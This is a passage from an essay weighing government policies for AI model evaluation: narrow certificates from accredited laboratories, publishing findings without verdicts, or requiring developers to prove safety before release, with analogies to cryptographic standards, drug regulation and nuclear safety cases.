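People who accept these limits can still disagree about what governments should do. One policy is to certify what laboratories can measure now. Most buyers will never read a 60-page evaluation, and the housing office has nobody who could judge one. A narrow certificate with a version number and an end date would give the office something to put in a contract. It would also bring in money for accredited laboratories and create a record of which tests predicted later problems. The cryptographic standard is in its third version, which could hardly have been written without experience of the first two. If governments wait for perfect tests, vendors will describe their products as safe in the meantime with no evidence.

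Without a certificate, buyers will rely on the vendor's brochure. This weakens the usual objection to issuing one, which is that buyers will read "certified" as "safe" however carefully the certifier words the statement. That risk is still a good reason to keep the word "safe" out of the certificate.

Others would publish the findings and certify nothing. On this view, the damage comes from reducing a complicated result to a yes or no. A company that needs a yes will look for the easiest way to get one, as the banks did with their ratings, and then has little reason to keep looking for faults. Publication lets other people find what the laboratory missed. Outsiders discovered the ROCA flaw by examining keys, then released free tools so that owners could test their own. Kalkar and colleagues partly agree, since they want IVOs to issue evidence and leave the verdicts to regulators, courts,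 insurers and buyers.

A published report is useful only if its readers have enough skill and time, and if it gives them enough detail. Some details would help attackers, and developers regard others as trade secrets. A large ministry or an insurer could make good use of a full report, but a small housing office would probably ask a consultant whether the product had passed.

The most demanding policy is to require proof of safety before release. Drug regulation puts this burden on the company selling a new medicine, not on its patients. AI developers know more about their models than anyone else and profit from selling them, so it is reasonable to make them supply the evidence. Proof before release matters most for open-weight models, because a developer can switch off a hosted model but can't recall an open-weight one once people have downloaded it. Under a draft bill that Anthropic has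 circulated in Congress, as Kalkar and colleagues describe it, the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk", such as 50 or more deaths. If developers had to prove safety first, missing evidence would delay a model instead of letting it through.

Literal proof that a model is safe is impossible. No affordable test can establish a very low harm rate, and if Vassilev's theorem is right, no finite set of guardrails stops every harmful prompt. A regulator that demanded such proof for every model would have to ban them all or accept bad arguments. Supporters can reply that they want what regulators ask of a nuclear plant, a safety case that survives hostile review. They can add that a developer who can't produce one for a model capable of helping to kill thousands of people shouldn't release it. The reply is persuasive for that small group of models. The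 same requirement would be odd for an assistant that drafts letters about rent, because the office can check the drafts and correct mistakes.
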